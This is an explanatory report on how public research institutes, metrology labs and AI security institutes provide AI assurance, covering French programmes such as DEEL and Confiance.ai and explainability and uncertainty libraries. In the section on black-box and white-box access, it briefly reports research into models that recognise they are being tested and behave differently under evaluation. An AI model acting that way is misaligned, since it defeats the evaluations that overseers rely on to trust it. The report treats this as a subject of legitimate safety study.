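# Publicly Funded Research Institutes and AI Assurance Outside the Frontier Labs

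## The public institutes and what AI assurance involves

AI assurance means producing evidence, by testing, inspection or audit, that an AI system meets stated requirements. A hospital wants such evidence before it relies on software to read X-rays, as does a ministry when a new chatbot might help somebody break into a power company's network. Developers produce some of it themselves, and private auditors sell more. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at over 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024. Public institutes supply much of the rest of the evidence, along with some of the test methods and software that auditors and developers use.

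These institutes work outside the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The oldest institutes calibrated weights and wrote standards for screw threads long before they worked on AI. The youngest were founded in 2023 or later and study only AI. The labs control access to the newest models, and computing power is expensive. Whether the institutes can keep assessing those models depends a good deal on which part of assurance is involved.

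### Building a test, running it, setting the pass mark, certifying

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. This is looser than the definition above because trustworthiness is not a specific requirement, but the guide later tightens it by adding that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." A test result counts as assurance only once somebody has decided what result is good enough.

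The four jobs in AI assurance are building the test, running it, setting the pass requirement and certifying the result. The guide uses a bias audit as its example, and a hypothetical case shows how the jobs differ. Suppose a company uses software to shortlist job applicants. Building the test means choosing a metric and some data, such as the share of women shortlisted divided by the share of men, over 2,000 applications with equivalent qualifications. Running the test means calculating that ratio. If the software shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.75.

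The company cannot tell from the 0.75 result alone whether it may use the software. In 1978 American regulators set a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of selection rates, below which they would generally see evidence of adverse impact. The software fails by that rule but would pass if the threshold were 0.7. An engineer can defend the metric on technical grounds, but setting the threshold means deciding how much unfairness to tolerate, which requires someone with the authority to do so. The guide therefore separates standards for test methods from standards for performance requirements.

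In the last step, certification, a certifier checks the evidence against the requirement and puts its name to the conclusion. Certification before a product goes on sale is part of what regulators call conformity assessment. An accreditor checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. In Britain this is UKAS, the national accreditation service. In January 2026, UKAS gave the standards body BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying AI, according to the BMTA, a British measurement and testing association.

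Certification in AI assurance is still limited. In September 2025 the UK government found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also worried that certifying assurance processes too early would imply a consensus that does not exist. Buyers also have to check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can be certified even if none of its systems has passed a bias test.

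Not all assurance involves testing. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* begins its list with impact assessment, which is used to anticipate a system's effects on matters such as equality and data protection. But the public institutes have put most of their technical effort into tests, and a bad test can itself do harm. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure is weak because the claim is hedged twice, but it does suggest that someone still needs to check the metrics in an off-the-shelf tool.

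### Five kinds of institute

In other industries, a single organization sometimes does most of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. No American agency does all of that for AI. In the US and Europe, several kinds of organization share the work, and they differ in who funds them and whom they serve.

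| Kind of institute | Who pays | Main customer | What it produces | Legal power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological research institutes (IRT SystemX in France) | The state and industrial partners | The partners, then industry at large | Methods and open-source tools | None |
| Applied research organisations (Fraunhofer in Germany, LIST in Luxembourg) | Government grants, research projects and client contracts | Companies and public bodies that commission work | Tools, test methods, studies of particular systems | None |
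| Measurement laboratories (LNE in France, NPL in the UK) | The state, plus fees for services | Manufacturers, regulators, assurance firms | Metrics, test methods, test results | None of their own; a law may demand tests that they carry out |
| Government AI safety and security institutes (UK AISI, CAISI in the US) | The state | Governments | Evaluations of advanced models, evaluation software, research | None in the UK or US |
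| Standards bodies (ISO, CEN-CENELEC, BSI) | Members, sales of standards, some public money | Industry and regulators | Agreed definitions, methods and requirements | None of their own; laws can give their standards legal effect |

A technological research institute, or IRT, turns research into industrial methods, and the companies that share its costs also bring it their problems. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* places the value of AI in how well people accept it and how well it fits into larger systems, rather than in the models themselves. This engineering view suits an institute whose partners want to put components into products. The institute's largest effort of this kind, the Confiance.ai programme, brought together nearly fifty companies and academic groups.

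Applied research organisations do similar work but are funded differently. Fraunhofer, a network of more than 70 German institutes, receives base funding from the federal and state governments and earns most of the rest through contracts and competitive project grants. One client can therefore commission a study of a single system without assembling a consortium.

Measurement laboratories come to AI from metrology, the science of measurement. A national metrology institute lets a factory trust its scales by providing a national reference to which their calibration can be traced. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan argues that the same discipline can give people grounds for trusting an algorithm. The analogy is limited because robustness and fairness have no equivalent of the reference kilogram, and much of the work is deciding what to measure.

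A British public contract gives the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) £10.5 million before tax to run a Centre for AI Measurement, according to a notice on the government's procurement site (Find a Tender, 2026). The contract requires NPL to research performance measures for AI, with a focus on highly capable systems, and to help industry develop and validate assurance products. NPL wants the centre to bring assurance tools to market faster, so public money is paying for methods that private firms will sell.

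Its French counterpart, LNE (2025), has specialised in AI metrology for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations. It also belongs to INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security. These evaluations are good evidence of testing experience but weaker evidence of experience with frontier models, because they cover language processing, image processing and robotics, and most of that period came before modern chatbots.

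Government AI safety and security institutes work for the state. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) exists to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and reports having more than 100 technical staff. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology moved elsewhere in July 2026, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office. The institute's website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

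Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and runs on $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British budget. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. The older name is still more familiar.

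CAISI also shows that the five kinds overlap, because its parent, NIST, is a measurement laboratory. NIST's overview of its AI work (2026) lists research on measuring trustworthiness alongside evaluations of frontier models before release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

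Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI's early access came under threat in 2026.

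Standards bodies differ from the other organisations in this section because many are private associations, and the experts who draft their documents are mostly paid by companies, universities or government agencies. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. But under European law, once the EU has cited a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

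### Black-box and white-box access

How much a tester can learn about an AI system depends on how much of it they can see. For example, a tester might want to know whether a bank's chatbot will reveal one customer's balance to another. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It may also include gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. The tester can use gradients to search for wordings that make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance, instead of guessing at them.

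Black-box access is enough to test many requirements. The shortlisting audit above, for example, needs only the applications and the resulting decisions. Black-box access is not enough when a system may behave differently under test than in use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even a thousand safe answers would not show whether a chatbot always protects balances or does so only when the conversation looks like a test. A tester with white-box access could look for a pattern of activations associated with test-like conversations, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. This would not be proof either, because nobody can yet interpret activations with certainty and the tester may have found the wrong pattern.

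A tester can have access to a model without knowing how the company built it. According to The Star, researchers at UK AISI do not receive this information for the top models. The UK government found that commercial auditors' clients also withhold information, either to protect commercial secrets or because they do not know what an auditor needs and fear giving away too much. Companies also have a fair argument for limiting access, since each additional person who can reach a model's weights could leak them. RUSI (2026), from the British defence think tank, therefore treats outside access to frontier models as a security problem as well as a condition of good assessment.

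Institutes can study open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download their parameters and run them. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on open models alone would therefore be studying capabilities several months behind the frontier, at least on cyber tasks.

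### Assuring an application, assessing a model

The X-ray software does one task, in known hospitals, on known kinds of image, so a tester can write down a requirement and test against it. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, because the probability of seeing no errors, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 0.05 when the error rate *p* is about 3/*n*. Three thousand error-free cases therefore support a claim of less than one error in a thousand. The claim holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, and a tester can come reasonably close to this by using images from the right hospitals.

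Nobody can draw that sample for a general-purpose model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes frontier AI as able to serve many purposes, whereas conventional tools perform a specific task. Assessors instead ask what a general-purpose model can do when pushed hard and what it tends to do when left to itself. Those questions are harder to settle. Success at a task proves that a model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. A model that fails to find a way into a test network may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

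There is often no pass mark either. The committee puts the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's framework. Much of UK AISI's work with frontier models therefore counts as expert advice rather than assurance by the government guide's standard.

Neither kind of work can replace the other, even when both involve the same model. The bank's chatbot may run on a model that a government institute has tested for whether it helps with bioweapons, but the bank can't learn from that result how the chatbot will handle customers' balances. That depends on what data the bank has connected and what instructions it has written. It also depends on the model, so if the developer updates the model, the bank's old test results no longer describe the system in use.

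### Which tasks need the newest models

The four tasks depend on the frontier labs to different degrees. Building a test takes specialists and a model to try it on. An older or open-weight model is often enough, though a test that is too hard for this year's models may be trivial for next year's. Running a test on a frontier model before release requires the developer's permission. It can also take a lot of computing power if the model must work for hours on each task and the tester must repeat the task many times to get a stable result. Setting a pass requirement takes authority more than hardware, but those who set it still have to know roughly what current models can do. A certifier can assess a company's management process from documents and interviews, but certifying how a model behaves requires test results from someone with access to the model.

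The central question is therefore which of these tasks the institutes can do well without access to the newest models or large amounts of compute. The answer depends largely on how well methods that work on older or smaller models also work on their successors.

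## How French technological research institutes produce shared tools

The French technological research institutes mostly do work that doesn't require permission from a frontier lab. Their engineers build tests and tools for aircraft cameras, welding lines and gas depots, using models that their industrial partners own or can train. The funding is unusual because the companies pay into the public programme and receive no grants from it.

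### How state and industry share costs and results

France's national research agency (ANR) set the institutes' founding rules in its 2010 call for proposals, *Investissements d'avenir*. The state pays at most half of an institute's eligible spending over ten years. Much of the rest has to come from companies, though local authorities and EU funds can also contribute. Companies may contribute cash, equipment or staff time. If Airbus lends an engineer to an institute, for example, that engineer's time counts towards the private share.

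The state selected eight institutes in early 2012, according to *Évaluation économétrique de l'impact des Instituts de Recherche Technologique (IRT)* (Eparvier, Fichet de Clairfontaine and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the French government. IRT SystemX, near Paris, dates from 2012 and IRT Saint Exupéry, in Toulouse, from 2013. By the end of 2019, the state had committed €778 million to the eight institutes, and other funders had contributed €602 million, including €517 million from the private sector. The private share is substantial, but the exact split is unclear because the state's figure counts promised funding while the other funders' figure counts contributions already made.

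The public and private partners agree on a five- to ten-year research plan, then divide it into projects. For each project, companies supply a problem from their own business, staff, and often some data. In 2018, partners' employees filled about 55 of the 180 full-time posts at SystemX and 81 of the 180 at Saint Exupéry. ANR wanted these mixed teams to share buildings. An engineer on loan from a car factory can say early whether a method would work there, and bring it back to the factory when the loan ends.

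Ownership is less evenly shared. Under the founding rules, each result should preferably have a single owner, either the institute or one of its public research partners. Companies that contributed to the research get the first right to exploit the results, on financial terms negotiated with the institute. They may get an exclusive licence, sometimes limited to one sector. If they do not use this right within an agreed period, the institute may license the result to another company or give it to a start-up.

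These rules don't require open source. The call's phrase "in an open mode" only means that all the partners can see the results. Releasing a tool to everyone is a later decision, and doing so makes an exclusive licence nearly worthless. Partners can accept that loss more easily for a tool that none of them sells, such as one that checks whether a set of images includes enough bad weather. IRT SystemX publishes its tools as open source because it wants as many organisations as possible to adopt and improve them.

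### DEEL and the certification of neural networks

Aircraft makers have to show a regulator that their software does what it should. With conventional software, engineers write a requirement, break it into smaller ones and trace each to the code that implements it. An assessor can also pick any line of code and trace it back to the requirement it serves.

This tracing fails for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers write the code that trains the network, but its behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights, and no single weight corresponds to "detect a wet runway at dusk". *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies this as a gap in the current aircraft certification process.

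DEEL, short for Dependable and Explainable Learning, is a research programme on this problem. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* traces the programme's origin to September 2017. Two Quebec organisations, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and the data institute IVADO, joined in March 2018. Work started in France in September 2018 and in Quebec in May 2019.

The programme set up a working group on certification, with experts from companies including Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the railway operator SNCF. The group published its analysis in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). It identified two basic differences between machine learning and ordinary software. Machine learning is statistical, whereas conventional programs are essentially deterministic, and its behaviour comes from data more than from instructions. The group derived seven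 challenges from these differences, and the table shows how they apply to a hypothetical runway detector.

| Challenge | What it means for a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How often will it miss a runway, and how sure can anyone be of that number? |
| Resilience | Can the aircraft still land safely after the detector makes a mistake? |
| Specifiability | Can engineers write down everything that counts as a runway? |
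| Data quality and representativeness | Do the training images cover the airports, weather and light that pilots will meet? |
| Explainability | Can an engineer find out why it marked a road as a runway? |
| Robustness | Does the answer stay right when there is glare or dirt on the lens? |
| Verifiability | Can anyone show, by test or by proof, that it meets its requirements? |

The first challenge is hard to meet through testing alone. Under aviation guidance, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, supporting that claim would take three billion hours of flawless testing, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers of conventional aircraft systems supplement testing with independent backups, so that no single error causes an accident, and with analysis to show that the backups work. Neural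 networks pose a problem partly because much of this analysis depends on people being able to read a component's design.

The working group aimed to share knowledge, identify the obstacles and guide research, not to write a certification method. Delseny and colleagues call the paper a snapshot of unfinished work. They argue that new certification practices should come from engineers and data scientists who work with machine learning, just as older software standards came from agreement among practitioners. A specialist from EASA, the European aviation regulator, reviewed the second version, but no civil aviation authority was among the contributing organisations.

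The group also considered only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, and it left out cybersecurity. These limits were sensible for a first study of aircraft components, but they make the results harder to apply to chatbots. Developers train the language models behind chatbots largely on unlabelled text and then by trial and error, and deliberate attacks on them are one of the main worries.

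To address some of the seven challenges, DEEL's researchers have released five open software libraries, including Xplique for explaining a model's outputs and Puncc for measuring its uncertainty. They also published LARD, a dataset with more than 17,000 synthetic images of runways and over 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings. A university group can use the dataset to work on the runway problem without asking an aircraft maker for data.

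### Confiance.ai, from a gas depot to a software library

Confiance.ai addressed the same concerns in more industries. It began in January 2021 under IRT SystemX, as part of a government "grand challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Its 13 founders were four research bodies and nine companies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. They announced a budget of €45 million over four years in the press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). By October 2021, they had chosen six industrial problems and assembled the first 20 components.

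One problem came from Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases and uses cameras to count the bottles it stores outdoors. Its counting model had been trained mainly on sunny daytime pictures, so it made more mistakes at night and in bad weather. Retraining the model to fix this would require labelled pictures of rainy nights, which can be hard to collect.

Researchers at IRT SystemX developed NeuralDE, an open-source library that processes images before they reach the model. It removes raindrops and snowflakes and makes night scenes look like daytime ones, so the counting model can handle them as normal images without further training. SystemX reports that this halved the counting error at night and raised accuracy above 98%, and that Air Liquide now uses NeuralDE in production.

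The production use is stronger evidence than the percentages, which SystemX published without the number of test images. NeuralDE also does more to improve a system than to assure it. Software that alters a night image could remove a bottle or add one that wasn't there, so Air Liquide still needs to test the library and the counting model together.

Renault had already shown that AI could inspect welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers hesitated to use the system where an operator was checking the work, especially on critical welds. They needed evidence that they could trust it, which a better model alone would not have provided. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the partners used the programme's tools to evaluate how robust and explainable the system was and how well it could be monitored. This was the first evaluation of the method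 from start to finish.

By its end, the programme had produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, and the partners had tried them on about a dozen industrial cases, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, counts more than a hundred software components at varying levels of maturity in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Both counts can be right, since one tool may contain several components.

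The maturity of the tools matters more than their number. TADkit, for example, combines more than ten methods for finding anomalies in readings taken over time, such as a machine's sensor data. SystemX rates it at level 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means a proof of concept. A company can experiment with a tool at that level but has to do a lot more work before depending on it.

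### After the programme money ended

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, according to the trade publication ActuIA. Research software decays quickly without maintenance, because the libraries it depends on change and the doctoral students who wrote it leave. The partners therefore needed an organisation to keep the tools working.

The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit first announced as a foundation, was created in Brussels in September 2025. Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and IRT SystemX led a year of preparation, with support from the state investment programme France 2030. Public money therefore supported the tools through the transition, and the association has not yet shown that it can maintain them without that funding.

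The early signs are fairly good. By November 2025 the European Trustworthy AI Association had more than 30 member organisations, including laboratories in eight countries, and had made about 30 open-source releases in four quarterly rounds. Members share the cost of maintenance, and the association offers training and expert support. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, includes an introduction to the association.

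There is less evidence that the tools are used. Besides Air Liquide's use of NeuralDE, IRT SystemX reports that Naval Group and Valeo have built DQM, a library for measuring data quality, into their engineering methods. All three companies helped found Confiance.ai. Their use of the tools is meaningful, since companies often pay for research and then ignore it, but it does not show that outsiders find the tools useful. The association's own summary gives the number of members and releases but not the number of users.

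Companies are also selling services around the results. ActuIA reports that Airbus Protect offers tools for regulatory compliance and that Sopra Steria helps clients put trustworthy AI into production. The partners also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. A small manufacturer may find a paid service more practical than a free library its staff can't operate. Private firms then earn money by supporting tools that the public partly paid to develop.

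### Whose problems the tools solve

The main objection to this model is that industrial partners can steer public research towards their own products. The rules give their representatives a majority on the institutes' boards, and Eparvier and colleagues write that companies set the research programmes according to the market. Of the co-funding that they could trace, Airbus provided 18.7% at Saint Exupéry and Renault 21.1% at SystemX. Large manufacturers can dictate the agenda as a group, though neither of these companies could have done so alone.

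The association's choice of problems reflects who pays for the research. Its examples include autonomous driving, aircraft landing, predictive maintenance and factory inspection. None concerns hiring, lending or welfare, where the people most affected by an error seldom pay for research. A bias audit of software that shortlists job applicants, for instance, would need a sponsor from outside the current funders.

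Small companies have a separate complaint about ownership. In *Question écrite n° 77683*, Launay, a member of the National Assembly, asked the economy minister how the institutes handle intellectual property when a small firm pays half the cost of a project. A large partner, by contrast, has lawyers to negotiate its licence and can spread the cost over many products.

The institutes can reply that companies bring real problems and people who will use the answers. Air Liquide's rainy depot and Renault's cautious managers support this, because a laboratory working alone might never have learned of either. But another French scheme, the "AI Challenges", also started from the needs of companies and public bodies, and according to the Cour des comptes, the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. This was partly because nobody had rigorously evaluated how robust it was for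 the intended use. Confiance.ai's tools are meant to provide that kind of evaluation, so the low adoption is a reason to develop them as well as a warning that they might not be used either.

Industrial influence would matter more if the institutes certified products. They present themselves as "trustworthy third-parties" in IRT SystemX's *Research Technology Organisations, IRTs (Institut de Recherche Technologique)* (2023). That claim is reasonable for providing a neutral place where competitors can work together, but much weaker for judging a partner's product, given who sits on the boards. Releasing tools as open source helps because a regulator or critic can inspect the method and run it on different data, but it cannot correct the choice of what to measure.

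A European carmaker sponsored the association's public competition on weld inspection, supplied the data, and chose the qualities and metrics behind the "trust score". More than a thousand submissions raised the score from 30 to 85, which shows progress on the carmaker's definition of trust. A safety inspector might give more weight to missed defects and rank the entries differently.

The Cour des comptes credits Confiance.ai with putting its components online and judges that France has made real progress on trustworthy AI. It also found that two government grand challenges, Confiance.ai's and another on medical diagnosis, lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the state then kept incomplete records of the public money and its results. Those records are too incomplete to calculate a reliable return on the €45 million.

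The evidence about the institutes as a whole is firmer, though it covers all their fields and not just AI. Eparvier and colleagues compared small and medium-sized companies that co-funded IRT projects with similar companies that had not taken part, and found that the co-funders' research budgets grew 18.8% faster over two years. Part of this difference arises because companies report their payments to the institutes as research spending. The co-funders were no more likely to apply for patents, perhaps because the rules give patents to the institutes.

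### From industrial models to language models

In June 2026 SystemX launched a 48-month successor project called CSIA, or "Trust in AI Systems". According to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), the project covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. Its nine partners, including Thales, Safran, Naval Group and the aerospace laboratory ONERA, plan to add their methods to the association's collection and want to adapt the existing tools to the EU's AI Act.

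The partners will test their work on about ten cases, and SystemX has described three: a chatbot that answers questions about historical flight data, a system that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a ship route planner that learns by trial and error. Only the chatbot depends on a language model. Confiance.ai had already included one text task, sentiment analysis of social media posts, so the work on language is expanding only modestly.

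The chatbot is a good choice for engineers with this background because testers can check its answers. If a user asks how many flights landed late at Toulouse in March, a tester can compare the answer with the number in the database. The partners can measure how often the chatbot is right, much as they did for welds and gas bottles.

This work provides assurance for an application and does not assess the model behind it. No frontier lab is among the partners, and the project's stated aims do not cover dangerous capabilities. The Toulouse researchers deal somewhat more directly with language models in Interpreto, a library for explaining them, but it too is for people who already have a model to examine.

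The schedule is a further limit, because CSIA will run until 2030 and AI models may change considerably before then. Confiance.ai began almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and in March 2024 its partners still listed trust in generative AI among the problems for later projects. Checking a chatbot against a flight database will still work if the partners replace the model behind it, but a tool that relies on one model's internal structure may need rebuilding if that structure changes.

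## Open libraries for explaining models and measuring uncertainty

Engineers can download three of the Toulouse institute's libraries for free: Xplique explains image classifiers and similar models, Interpreto explains language models, and Puncc measures uncertainty. Only Puncc comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds under a stated condition. Researchers, including the explanation libraries' own developers, have found several ways in which explanations mislead people.

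### Attribution with Xplique

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes a library with more than 14 such methods for images, tables and time series. By the time Fel wrote his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the library covered more than 50 research papers.

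Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. Suppose a detector gives a picture of a runway a score of 0.9. An engineer covers one patch of the picture with grey and runs the detector again. If the score falls to 0.3, the patch gets an attribution of 0.6. In general, the attribution of patch *i* is

*φᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ),

where *f*(*x*) is the score for the full picture and *x*₋ᵢ is the picture with patch *i* covered. The engineer repeats this for every patch. Black-box access is enough, provided that the model returns a score and not just a label.

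Integrated gradients needs white-box access. It starts from a blank image, the baseline, and fades in the real picture in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient of the score for each pixel. The attribution of pixel *i* is

*φᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at *x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*)] d*t*,

where *x′* is the baseline and *t* runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real picture). These attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

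Occlusion and integrated gradients can give different results for the same model. For example, a toy detector might multiply the strengths of two cues, runway edges (2) and centre-line markings (3), to get a score of 6. Removing either cue reduces the score to zero, so occlusion assigns 6 to each cue, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients splits the score equally, assigning 3 to each. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who worries that dirt on the lens will hide the centre line needs the occlusion result, because it shows what happens when that cue disappears.

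### Concepts with CRAFT

A heatmap shows which pixels matter but not what about them matters. In one example, a widely used image classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) traced the mistake to two patterns that they recognised as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people shovelling snow often wear ski pants.

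CRAFT starts with the pictures that a model assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It runs each crop through the first part of the network and records the activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices, *U* and *W*, that contain no negative numbers and whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across the crops. Each row of *U* shows how strongly each concept is present in one crop. If the engineer asks for 25 concepts, each crop is described by 25 numbers instead of what may be thousands of activations. No entry in either matrix is negative, so concepts can add together but not cancel out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. A person still has to look at the crops where a concept is strongest and decide that it means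 "dirt".

A concept that people recognise may have no effect on the model's answer, so CRAFT also measures importance. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*Sᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | *M*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the model's output and *M*₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the output's variance when only concept *i* changes, averaged over many settings of the others. If the shovel score were twice the "dirt" multiplier plus the "ski pants" multiplier, the indices would be 0.8 for "dirt" and 0.2 for "ski pants", because variance grows with the square of the weight.

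When a concept seems to mix several things, the engineer can repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to separate them. For this method, the engineer must be able to read a layer's activations and run the rest of the model on altered ones. The activations must also be non-negative, which is common in image classifiers but not in language models.

### Testing an explanation by deletion

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually uses. The deletion test checks a heatmap by removing pixels, starting with those marked as most important, and recording the model's score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, covering the top tenth of the pixels might reduce the runway score from 0.9 to 0.2, whereas covering a random tenth might leave it at 0.8. The result is the area under the curve of scores, where lower is better. The CRAFT paper applies the same test to concepts.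 Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the score faster than removing them in the order given by an older gradient-based measure.

The engineer has to fill the removed areas with something, and the choice of filler can skew the result. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that the test favours attribution methods that use the same filler internally. A picture full of grey squares also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. A variant called ROAR avoids this problem by retraining the model after each removal, but it then tests the retrained models rather than the original.

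The attribution methods have related problems. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gradients describe the effect of tiny changes and don't reliably predict the effect of larger ones, while methods that hide parts of the input give the model inputs unlike its training data.

Other tests have their own biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test that checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients passes this test automatically, so passing doesn't show whether the heatmap is useful. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that an existing pair of metrics can compare methods unfairly when the methods' scores have different averages. An auditor who reports a faithfulness score should therefore report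 which test produced it and how the test removed information.

### One sentence through Interpreto

Interpreto applies attribution and concept-based explanation methods to text models. IRT Saint Exupéry led its development with partners including Renault, Thales and the engineering school CentraleSupélec. The library works with models in the format used by Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models.

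*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates attribution on a small model that assigns text to one of six emotions, using the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A method called LIME then hides random selections of tokens and records the model's score for "joy" each time. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and each word's weight is its attribution. The method identifies "thrilled" as the main reason for the prediction.

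For models that generate text, the user must first pick an output token to see which input words influenced it, because each output token is a separate prediction with its own attributions.

The engineer can also analyse the same sentence with the concept part of the library. The engineer splits the model at a chosen layer and runs a large collection of other texts through the first part. The library factorises the resulting activations into perhaps 20 concepts, much as CRAFT does, for example with a variant that allows negative values. To interpret the concepts, it lists the words that activate each one most strongly or uses another language model to write a label. It then converts the activations for the "thrilled" sentence into 20 concept strengths and uses gradients to show which concepts raised the score for "joy".

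The labels are often the weakest part. In a demonstration on 100 news articles, the first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". These may be four patterns, or one that the method has split. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept makes no sense, nobody can reliably tell whether the problem lies in the model, the factorisation or the label.

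Interpreto's developers wrote automated tests for every function and tried the library on more than 15 model architectures, from BERT to Llama 3 and Qwen3. They also built simple models by hand, for which they knew the correct explanation, and checked that the library found it. These checks are evidence that the code computes what it should, but they don't show that its explanations are faithful for a real language model. The developers published no benchmark scores with the library. They cite an industrial case study on aviation notices to pilots, but three of its four authors also worked on Interpreto.

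### Prediction ranges with Puncc

Puncc measures how far a model's predictions tend to be from the truth, rather than explaining the model. Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux (*PUNCC*, 2023) built the library so that non-experts could use conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

The split version of the method works as follows. Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway, and the engineers accept that 10% of ranges will miss the true distance. They set aside 99 pictures that played no part in training and for which they know the distance. For each picture they calculate a score, here the size of the model's error in metres, and sort the 99 scores. With *n* scores and an error target *α*, the threshold is the score at position

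*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 40 metres and the model estimates 1,200 metres for a new picture, the range is 1,160 to 1,240 metres.

This works because, if the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no bigger than the threshold. In symbols, P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*, where *Y* is the true answer and *C*(*X*) is the range for input *X*.

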